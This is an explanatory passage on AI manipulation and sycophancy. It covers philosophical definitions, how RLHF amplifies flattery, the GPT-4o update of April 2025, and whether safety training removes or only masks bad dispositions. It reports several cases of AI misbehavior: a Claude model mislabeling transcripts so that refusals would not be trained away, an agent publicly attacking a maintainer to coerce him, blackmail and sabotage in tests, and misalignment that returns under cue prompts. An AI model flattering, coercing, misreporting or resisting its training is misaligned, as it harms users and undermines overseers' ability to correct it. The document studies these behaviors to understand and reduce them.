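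The mislabeling experiment suggests that models don't need a dramatic scene to misbehave. Claude models read transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether it had complied. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt said that a truthful label would be used to train such refusals away, and 16.7% of the time when the prompt reversed the consequence. The task was routine and involved no shutdown or secret affair, yet the expected consequences strongly affected the model's labels. The values it was protecting, such as opposition to mass surveillance, are more likely to come from Anthropic's post-training than from stories about evil AIs.

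Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then tried to coerce him into reversing the decision by publishing a personal attack on him. We can't tell from a single incident whether this behavior came from pretraining, later training or the agent's instructions.

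## Is imitated flattery or pressure manipulation if nothing is intended?

Many philosophers would say no, because they define manipulation partly by what the manipulator is trying to do. Other definitions are based only on how the influence works on its target, so under them an imitated guilt trip can be as manipulative as a planned one. The same words affect a user in the same way whichever definition is right. Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do next, for instance after a first attempt fails.

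### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what sets it apart. One idea is that it bypasses the target's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it but almost no everyday tactic, since the target of a guilt trip still deliberates. But if it means any influence that isn't rational, even dressing up for a date counts. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation makes people reason worse. Massimo Renzo, for example, requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with the target's efforts to respond to reasons.

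Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation to lying. Beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals: a belief should be true and relevant, a desire should fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move her away from what the manipulator takes to be these ideals. For example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve. On this account, a child who sulks because he sincerely thinks his wishes matter most is not manipulating anyone, and neither is an advertiser who believes his own advertisement. Anne Barnhill's definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, keeps the ideals but requires only that the influence make the target fall short of them, typically against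 her own interest.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version of this definition that requires someone to influence a decision "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting the target's weaknesses. Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for this view because the target usually notices them. Other philosophers count them as manipulation because such tactics pressure people without quite coercing them.

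Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless. On his definition, people act manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

1. They want someone to do, think or feel something, and they use some method to bring it about.
2. They disregard whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

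Klenk's account of manipulation requires an aim but no wish to mislead. He contrasts it with that of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for whom an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection. Sunstein's wording doesn't mention an aim. Klenk's later "indifference" account also moves away from requiring one. According to Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, the test in that account is whether an influence has a function, as when a website's design steers visitors, even if nobody intended the result.

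### Intent without a human mind

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition for AI systems. They describe manipulation along four axes:

- Incentive: whether influencing people would raise the system's reward, or lower its loss, during training.
- Intent: whether the system is acting on some kind of plan.
- Covertness: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
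- Harm: whether the influence leaves them worse off.

Pretraining is an odd case when manipulation is judged by incentives, because it gives the model an incentive to write like a manipulator but none to influence a reader. The loss falls when the model correctly predicts a guilt trip, but the text already exists, so no reader's reaction can change the loss. Training on human ratings does create an incentive to influence people, because a model can earn a higher reward by influencing the rater. Carroll and colleagues call imitation the simplest way for manipulation to arise in language models, and they warn that studying only the training objective can miss it because the problem lies in the data.

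They say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as engaged in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". This implies nothing about consciousness, and it doesn't relieve developers of responsibility. One way to make it more precise comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action *a* if it performed *a*, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better:

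EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every alternative b

EU is the expected utility according to the system's own goals and picture of the world. Suppose a chatbot's goal is long conversations, and it expects praise to keep a user talking for 20 minutes and criticism to keep him talking for 5. If it then praises him, it does so intentionally. But researchers can't simply look up a language model's goals or expectations.

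They can, however, change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Suppose one user responds well to praise and another says that praise makes him suspicious. A chatbot that praises both equally is probably repeating a habit. If it instead becomes blunt with the suspicious user and steers him to the same decision as the other user, it may have an aim. But a good imitation of a human flatterer would make the same switch, so the test can't show whether the aim belongs to the model or to a character it is simulating.

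Carroll and colleagues see a problem with requiring intent, because nobody agrees on how to measure it. They also see a problem with leaving it out, because a system that did something manipulative once while trying out actions during training would then count as a manipulator. Imitated flattery is not accidental in this way, because the model produces it reliably, but it may also be unplanned, serving no objective that involves the user.

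Google DeepMind defines manipulation as deliberate influence that bypasses reason, but the study doesn't measure intent. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues as a proxy for the harm of the process, which exists even if the attempt fails, and use changes in people's beliefs and behavior as a proxy for the harm of the outcome. In an ordinary chat, the same count would treat imitated and planned guilt trips alike. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as an AI covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them, which is closer to the definition by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum.

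### Three cases

Suppose a researcher gives a base model the opening "Dear Grandma, please don't show this to Dad", and the model continues with an invented arrest and a plea for bail money. Although the letter is full of manipulative tricks, it deceives nobody, because the researcher knows it is fiction and the grandmother doesn't exist. On all of these accounts, manipulation would begin only when somebody sent the letter to a real grandmother, and the sender would be the manipulator. A judge that counts manipulative cues would probably flag the letter anyway, so the rate of such cues in a base model's output doesn't measure how often manipulation occurs.

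The accounts differ on the other two cases. In one, an assistant calls a poor business plan brilliant because people typically praise such plans. In the other, a chatbot tells a user to leave his wife, as Sydney in effect told Kevin Roose.

| Account | Intent required | Praise for the plan | "Leave your wife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | None | Yes, if it gives the user nothing to reflect on | Yes, if it only plays on his feelings |
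| Barnhill | None in the wording | Yes, if it leaves him with a false belief against his interest | Yes, if it works through false claims or misplaced guilt |
| Renzo | To interfere with the target's reasoning | No | Only if the chatbot has that intention |
| Noggle | To lead the target astray | No, if the assistant is sincere or has no aim | Only if the chatbot is insincere |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | To influence covertly | No | No, because the appeal is open |
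| Klenk | An aim, but not to mislead | Only if the assistant has an aim for the user | Only if the chatbot has an aim for him |

For Noggle, whether the praise is manipulative depends partly on whether the assistant represents the plan as poor. If it doesn't, it resembles the sincere advertiser. If it lists the plan's fatal flaws when told that a rival wrote it, the praise looks more like a lie. Even then, the praise would be manipulative only if the assistant were trying to make the user believe it.

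On Klenk's later account, a model's training history could also matter. If a model keeps praising users because they rated praise highly, the praise plausibly has the function of pleasing them, whereas praise merely copied from web text may have no function. The same sentence could then be manipulative from one model and not from another, which is hard to accept from the user's point of view.

In the marriage case, the chatbot's appeal is too blatant to count as manipulation on the covert account. Carroll and colleagues would call open influence that the person doesn't accept coercion, but this chatbot can only write text and takes away none of the user's options. Noggle's account also has a strange result, because a lovesick character who sincerely believes that the user is unhappily married isn't trying to lead him astray and so wouldn't count as manipulative. Accounts based on the effect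 on the user do better here, because invented claims about his marriage can distort his judgment whether or not the chatbot or its character believes them.

### Whose intent could count?

The most obvious candidate for having an intention is the character. Marks and colleagues argue that we can sensibly attribute beliefs and goals to a character in a model's text even if we should hesitate to attribute them to the model. Although the character is fictional, it can manipulate a chatbot's user, because it is talking to him and he may act on what it tells him. He is in the position of Othello, whom Iago deceives, rather than that of the play's audience. In the business-plan case, though, the character may have no relevant intention either, if it is simply an enthusiastic person who likes the plan.

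The people who wrote the training text had intentions, but not toward chatbot users. A man who guilt-tripped his sister by email in 2014 was not trying to influence someone who uses a chatbot today. His purpose explains why the words are effective, but he isn't manipulating everyone who later reads something similar.

Developers usually don't intend their models to guilt-trip anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a looser requirement than intent, under which a system is manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation. In Marcia Baron's similar view, a manipulator only needs to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A company that finds guilt trips in its tests and releases the model anyway comes close to this, but it is harder to say the same of a company that had no reason to test for them.

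Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views of the model behind the Assistant character. In one, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has aims of its own and plays the character only as long as this serves them. In the other, the model is like an operating system or simulation engine. It runs the character but has no aims of its own, much as the laws of physics have none.

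If the mask picture is right, flattery could serve a goal that no study of the Assistant's personality would reveal, and the model could drop the character in an unfamiliar situation. If the engine picture is right, any intent belongs to the character, and giving the character better motives should remove it.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism selects among characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, and the model learns to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. For a lonely user, that character might be a needy friend. The friend isn't trying to increase the user's screen time, and the mechanism has no elaborate plan, but together they exploit the user's loneliness. A definition of manipulation that requires a single manipulator with a single intention would leave out this case.

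The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as if it were part of a data file. A model with its own agenda would presumably show more consistent goals outside the chat format.

A coin-flip experiment gives less support to the idea of a neutral engine. In a message from the user, a coin toss would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a dice problem or wrote a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, and the model completed it with the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, its base model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability. So the post-trained model's preferences affected words that the Assistant wasn't supposed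 to be writing. This could happen without a hidden schemer, because post-training may simply have taught the model to predict that events go the Assistant's way.

### Does it matter to the person affected?

A user who puts $40,000 into a doomed restaurant after hearing an assistant's false praise loses the same money whether or not the assistant planned the flattery. Ordinary judgments about people also suggest that manipulation requires little intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. It would also be odd to say young children can't manipulate their parents just because they don't form complicated plans. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* for stricter standards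 against manipulation for AI-generated content than we ordinarily apply to people.

The best reply is that intent helps predict what the chatbot will do next. Suppose a chatbot guilt-trips a user for wanting to ask his bank about the restaurant investment, and he tells it to stop. If the chatbot is only imitating, its next line depends on what people tend to say at that point, which may well be an apology. If it is trying to get him to invest, it will probably persist with a new tactic. It also has a reason to adapt to his weaknesses and to hide what it is doing from anyone testing it.

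A model that imitates a determined con artist can do these things too, so it is only somewhat reassuring that the model has no aim behind the character. But a character's aim normally ends with the transcript. An aim of the model's own could persist across conversations and characters, which would make it much more dangerous. It therefore seems best to judge whether an influence is manipulative by how it works on a person, and to investigate separately whether anything is aiming at the result.

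A developer can estimate how much pressure users face by counting cues in ordinary conversations and measuring their effects on people. To find out whether a model has an aim, the developer has to block one tactic and see whether another replaces it, across different characters and both with and without signs that the model is being tested.

Legal liability can also depend on intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulating a financial market is illegal in the US only if it is intentional, while UK law doesn't require intent. The EU's AI Act uses the word "purposefully" in its ban on certain manipulative techniques, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes interpreting that word using Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent. Under that interpretation, a company whose chatbot had learned from web text to guilt-trip users could argue that the habit, however regular, served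 no objective. That defense would probably be weaker if the company had known about the habit and left it in place.

The choice of definition also affects whether warnings are a good remedy. If manipulation must be hidden by definition, telling users about it should end it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation. A notice that an assistant praises most business plans might help someone discount the praise. But Klenk objects that the covert account puts too much of the burden on the people being influenced, and a guilt trip can work even on someone who recognizes it.

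## When does later training strengthen inherited flattery?

Preference training strengthens flattery when flattering replies earn higher rewards and the model already writes them fairly often. Both conditions vary between training runs, so some runs make a model much more sycophantic, while others change little or reduce the behavior.

### How a reward reweights replies

In RLHF, developers usually limit how far a model can go in pursuit of reward, because otherwise it would give up much of what it had learned for whatever scores highest. They train it to maximize

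average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before preference training and π is the model being trained. KL is the divergence from the pretraining loss, but here it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The number β sets the price of moving. The model that maximizes this expression has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

For a prompt x, the ideal trained model π* gives each reply y a probability proportional to its old probability, π₀(y | x), times a weight that grows with its reward, r(x, y). The sign ∝ means that these products are divided by their sum so the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

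Suppose a base model flatters in 30% of its replies to users' poems, and the reward gives flattering replies twice the weight of the others. The new share is

(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.3 ≈ 46%

If the base model flatters in 1% of its replies, the same reward raises the share to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99), or about 2%. The reward adds 16 percentage points in the first case and one in the second.

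A mild bias among raters can double the weight. In the usual model of human ratings, the difference in reward between two replies is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters choose the flattering reply two times out of three, the difference is log 2, which doubles the weight when β = 1. But when β = 0.1, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and even the model that started at 1% flatters 91% of the time after training. A low starting rate therefore keeps flattery rare only if β is fairly large.

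Preference training normally starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, SFT itself sharply increased flattery. The flattery that preference training strengthens therefore comes from both pretraining and SFT.

### The condition for sycophancy to rise

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Their first theorem says that agreement rises if it goes together with a high weight, exp(r/β), among the replies of the starting model. If each reply either agrees or doesn't, the change on one prompt is

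change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Here p is the starting share of agreeing replies, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β here.) The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost never agrees or almost always does. Training therefore has little to amplify in a model that sticks to what it knows whatever the user believes.

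The second theorem gives a simpler condition for weak training, where β is large. Agreement rises if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections do.

Stronger training can reverse the direction in which agreement changes. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correction in 20 scores 10 and the rest score 0, so corrections average only 0.5. With β = 10, a model's agreement rises from 30% to 30.4%. With stronger training, at β = 2, the few high-scoring corrections carry so much weight that agreement falls to 8%.

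Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias to the raters. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, it favors agreement whenever they do. Raters favor agreement in this sense when their average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one are positive. The researchers conjecture that the raters' bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person is more likely than an independent rater to hold the mistaken belief.

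These results assume unlimited comparison data for the reward model and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models make mistakes that language models can learn to exploit.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

If agreeing replies have twice the weight of the others, the penalty halves their weight and their share goes back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model, measured by KL divergence, that keeps agreement from rising. But the penalty only returns the model to its starting rate of agreement, so any sycophancy it had before preference training remains.

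The correction also needs a program that detects agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. A model trained against such a detector might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when researchers used the reward to choose among finished replies.

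### Do people and reward models prefer flattery?

People sometimes prefer replies that flatter them, and training on those preferences can strengthen flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then tested which features predicted the reply people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but people also favored truthful replies. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. If β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, training on a 56% to 44% preference for flattery would raise the share of flattering replies from 30% to only about 35%.

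"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model scored a well-written sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

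The researchers used a reward model to pick each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. The figures therefore show how well very polished flattery can do rather than how often ordinary flattery wins. In the 95% comparison, the sycophantic replies may also have won partly because they were longer and more detailed, since the bare corrections gave no explanation.

Optimizing against this reward had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to whether the user liked a text, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, mistakes about poets and agreement with wrong answers both became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and the researchers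 concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and compared their average scores. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The increase was larger when there were more replies to choose from.

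The starting rate of flattery matters for this kind of selection too. If flattering replies always scored highest, choosing the best of eight replies would raise the share that flatter from 30% to 94%, but from 1% to only 8%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

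The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A modest change in how a developer weighs two rewards can make later training strengthen inherited flattery. Suppose the main reward scores flattering replies 0.5 lower than others and user ratings score them 1 higher, with β = 0.1 and a starting share of 30% flattering replies. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, flattering replies score 0.2 lower overall and their share falls to 5%. If it counts for 60%, they score 0.1 higher and their share rises to 54%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published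 the real ones.

The episode also fits the conjecture about who does the rating, because each thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt. But the update changed several things, including how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has not reported testing the new reward alone.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not measure sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. The company released it based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. User approval was a poor check because the training reward already included the same kind of approval.

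This is good evidence that a change in post-training can make a widely used assistant much more sycophantic. It is little help in estimating how much of the flattery came from pretraining, because the tendency that the main reward had been suppressing could have come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or the other rewards, and OpenAI has not published results for the base model.

### Why preference training often changes little

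Preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of the 9 comparisons by Yang and colleagues. One reason may be that sycophancy had little room to rise. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3's agreement with users rose only from 84.8% to 92.0%, but the odds of agreement roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.5, as they did in the example where flattery rose from 30% to 46%. The comparison is rough because the score combines many questions with different starting rates.

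A reward can also favor agreement on some prompts and correction on others, as the public reward models did. Average sycophancy may then hardly change, even though the model has become more sycophantic on some subjects and less so on others.

The choice of preference data also matters, as Blank and colleagues found. They started with Olmo 3 just after supervised fine-tuning, when it gave up 12% of its correct answers if challenged. They then trained it with DPO on pairs of replies, one from the large model Qwen3-32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. After this training, Olmo 3 gave up 35% of its correct answers if the large model's replies had been marked as preferred, and 0.6% if the small model's had been.

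The reweighting formula helps to explain this. If one model writes all the preferred replies and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

r(x, y) = log(p_preferred(y | x) / p_rejected(y | x))

Training on this reward favors whatever the first model does more often than the second, good or bad. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' own rates.

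Tülu 3's official preference data used replies from a large pool of models, rather than a fixed pair, and GPT-4o-style automatic judging. DPO on this data slightly lowered capitulation. When Blank and colleagues replaced the replies with ones from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled.

Their results also show that developers can't always predict the effect by looking for flattery in the data. In Olmo 3's preference data, 5.9% of preferred replies agreed with a stance in the prompt, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that reply was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Yet capitulation rose, and removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most likely to encourage it barely reduced it.

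This doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theorems, which concern the reward on prompts where the user is wrong. The preference data contained almost no conversations where a user disputed a correct answer, so the reward in that situation depended on how the model generalized from other examples. Yang and colleagues found a possible trace of the hidden signal in all three model families. Preferred replies lay slightly further along the model's internal sycophancy direction than rejected ones, although that direction may partly reflect a chatbot's tone.

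An increase in sycophancy during preference training can thus come partly from the models that wrote the data, not only from habits the student model already had. Blank and colleagues recommend taking preferred and rejected replies from models with similar levels of sycophancy. This should keep preference training from adding much capitulation, but it would leave the starting rate largely unchanged.

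## Does later training remove manipulative dispositions or only hide them?

Later training can remove manipulative dispositions or only hide them, depending on the behavior and on how developers train against it. Training on examples that closely resemble a test can nearly eliminate failures on that test while the model still misbehaves in other situations. Training that gives reasons for good behavior carries over to a wider range of situations. No experiment seems to have shown that any method completely removes an inherited disposition.

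### How to tell removal from masking

Training has removed a behavior, rather than only masked it, if the behavior stays gone in new contexts and after further training on unrelated material. The further training has to be unrelated because almost any model will threaten people if someone trains it to.

Many results fall between the two. Write r₀ for the rate of the behavior before safety training, r₁ for the rate after it and r₂ for the rate after unrelated training:

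share returned = (r₂ − r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)

Suppose a chatbot guilt-trips 10% of users who want to cancel a subscription, and safety training cuts this to 1%. If the rate rises to 4% after the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on tax questions, the fine-tuning has undone a third of the reduction. Undoing none of it would mean that safety training had removed the disposition, at least as far as this test can detect, while undoing all of it would mean that safety training had only hidden the disposition.

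Researchers can look for masking in four ways:

- Unfamiliar situations: they test the model on cases unlike its safety training. Bad behavior there shows that the training did not reach those cases. It does not show that the behavior is inherited, because later training can also create new faults.
- Further fine-tuning: they train the finished model on something else and test it again. If the behavior returns, the safety training was easy to undo. To show that an old habit came back, they also need a comparison model that never had it.
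- A different persona: they give the AI another name or role. If it then behaves worse, its good behavior depends partly on playing the Assistant. The role must not itself call for manipulation.
- Internal measurements: they look for the trait in the model's activations or weights. Finding it proves little unless it is also active in ordinary conversations.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from choosing blackmail allow a direct comparison of training methods. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious method of training on examples of the desired behavior. They had Claude generate dilemmas structured like the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI declined the unethical option. The average rate of misaligned behavior across tests of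 blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers kept the same kind of dilemma but changed the responses. They gave the model extra instructions when generating the new responses, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts still declined, but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%. Since the AI makes the right choice in both sets of transcripts, the reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference.

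In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI advised them on what to do. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens in which the AI faced the dilemma. The improvement also generalized better, with the model trained on advice doing best on a broader automated test of misaligned behavior.

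The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%, little better than with no extra training.

A good score on one test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas. We would expect this if the training suppressed bad behavior only in situations similar to its examples. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the experiments on Sonnet 4 suggest the same thing.

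Some of the gains also lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model, and the three that had first been trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage over the fourth. But the reinforcement learning used only harmlessness tasks, so the experiment did not test whether the gains would survive unrelated training.

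Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether a value they had added to Llama 3.1 8B would survive unrelated training. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning after training on about 3,000 invented documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The experiment was small and measured compassion for animals rather than manipulation, but it shows that a trained value can fade without anyone training against it.

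### Do models spring back toward pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model whose good behavior fades tends to return to what it learned first rather than drift in any direction. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model, the faster it goes back when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

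Their theory measures behavior by compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits, because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit. Ji and colleagues then ask how much worse a model compresses its pretraining data and its alignment data after a little training on something else. According to their theorem, the change is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

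change on alignment data / change on pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model loses about 1,000 times as much of its fit to the alignment data as of its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two connected springs, where the same pull stretches the weak one much more than the stiff one. The theorem assumes that the model learns all the data together, whereas developers train in stages. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which the researchers call the main theoretical limitation.

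To test whether models resist changes from further training, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on the responses of later ones, and later versions on the responses of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the responses are, so it is an imperfect measure of how easily a model changes.

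The rebound experiment bears more directly on whether later training only hides a disposition. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but during the unsafe training their safety dropped faster and ended up lower. The decline then leveled off, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behavior. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. Among three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was faster in larger models. It was also faster in models with more pretraining, over a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

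These results show that a small amount of opposite training can undo a larger amount of alignment training. They are weaker evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, because the unsafe examples taught the model to be unsafe. All of the models were small by current standards, and none of the experiments measured flattery, guilt-tripping or threats.

### Replications and a challenge

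Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiment on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models again returned quickly to their starting point, but the length of the first training made no difference. Models that had learned to be broadly misaligned also went back to normal after a few steps of harmless training. So recently learned behavior seems easy to reverse, whether it is good or bad.

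They also found that narrow training is more fragile, and their theory offers a reason. In its simplest form, the pull back from the current behavior is

pull = −s · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σ bᵢ²

Here s is the probability of a safe reply, aᵢ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens when the reply will be safe, and bᵢ are those when it will be unsafe. A negative value pulls the model away from safety. For example, if s = 0.9 and unsafe replies begin with one of 20 equally likely tokens, then Σ bᵢ² = 0.05. The pull is then −0.895 if every safe reply begins with the same token (Σ aᵢ² = 1), but only −0.085 if safe replies begin with one of ten equally likely tokens (Σ aᵢ² = 0.1).

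The experiments fit this prediction. Models that learned safety from replies in a fixed template lost it faster than models that learned from varied replies. This happened even when the second round of training used ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety, so the result avoids the main weakness of the earlier rebound experiment. A chatbot that has learned to give one stock apology instead of a guilt trip might also lose that behavior quickly under further training, though nobody seems to have tested this.

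Some of the unrelated examples may cause more reversion than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a 2026 paper that extends elasticity to individual examples, reports that reversion comes mostly from examples whose answers differ sharply from the aligned model's predictions.

A three-stage experiment by Huang and colleagues is the strongest challenge to judging a model by its behavior. They trained models toward one behavior, reversed it until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then trained toward the first behavior again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned. Models with nearly equal scores therefore still differed because of their earlier training. In models that had been misaligned and then repaired, a few steps of malicious training brought the misalignment back. Elasticity alone doesn't explain the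 faster relearning, because a model that had returned to its pretrained state should relearn at the same speed regardless of the training in between.

### Behavior that returns with a cue

A model can also misbehave again without any new training. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to repair a model with emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested such repairs with prompts that resembled the original bad data.

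After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt told it to answer inside a piece of Python code, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. The chat training had therefore worked well but incompletely, and ordinary questions could hardly reveal the remaining misalignment.

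Mixing the good and bad examples hid much more misalignment. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but reached 22.3% with the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

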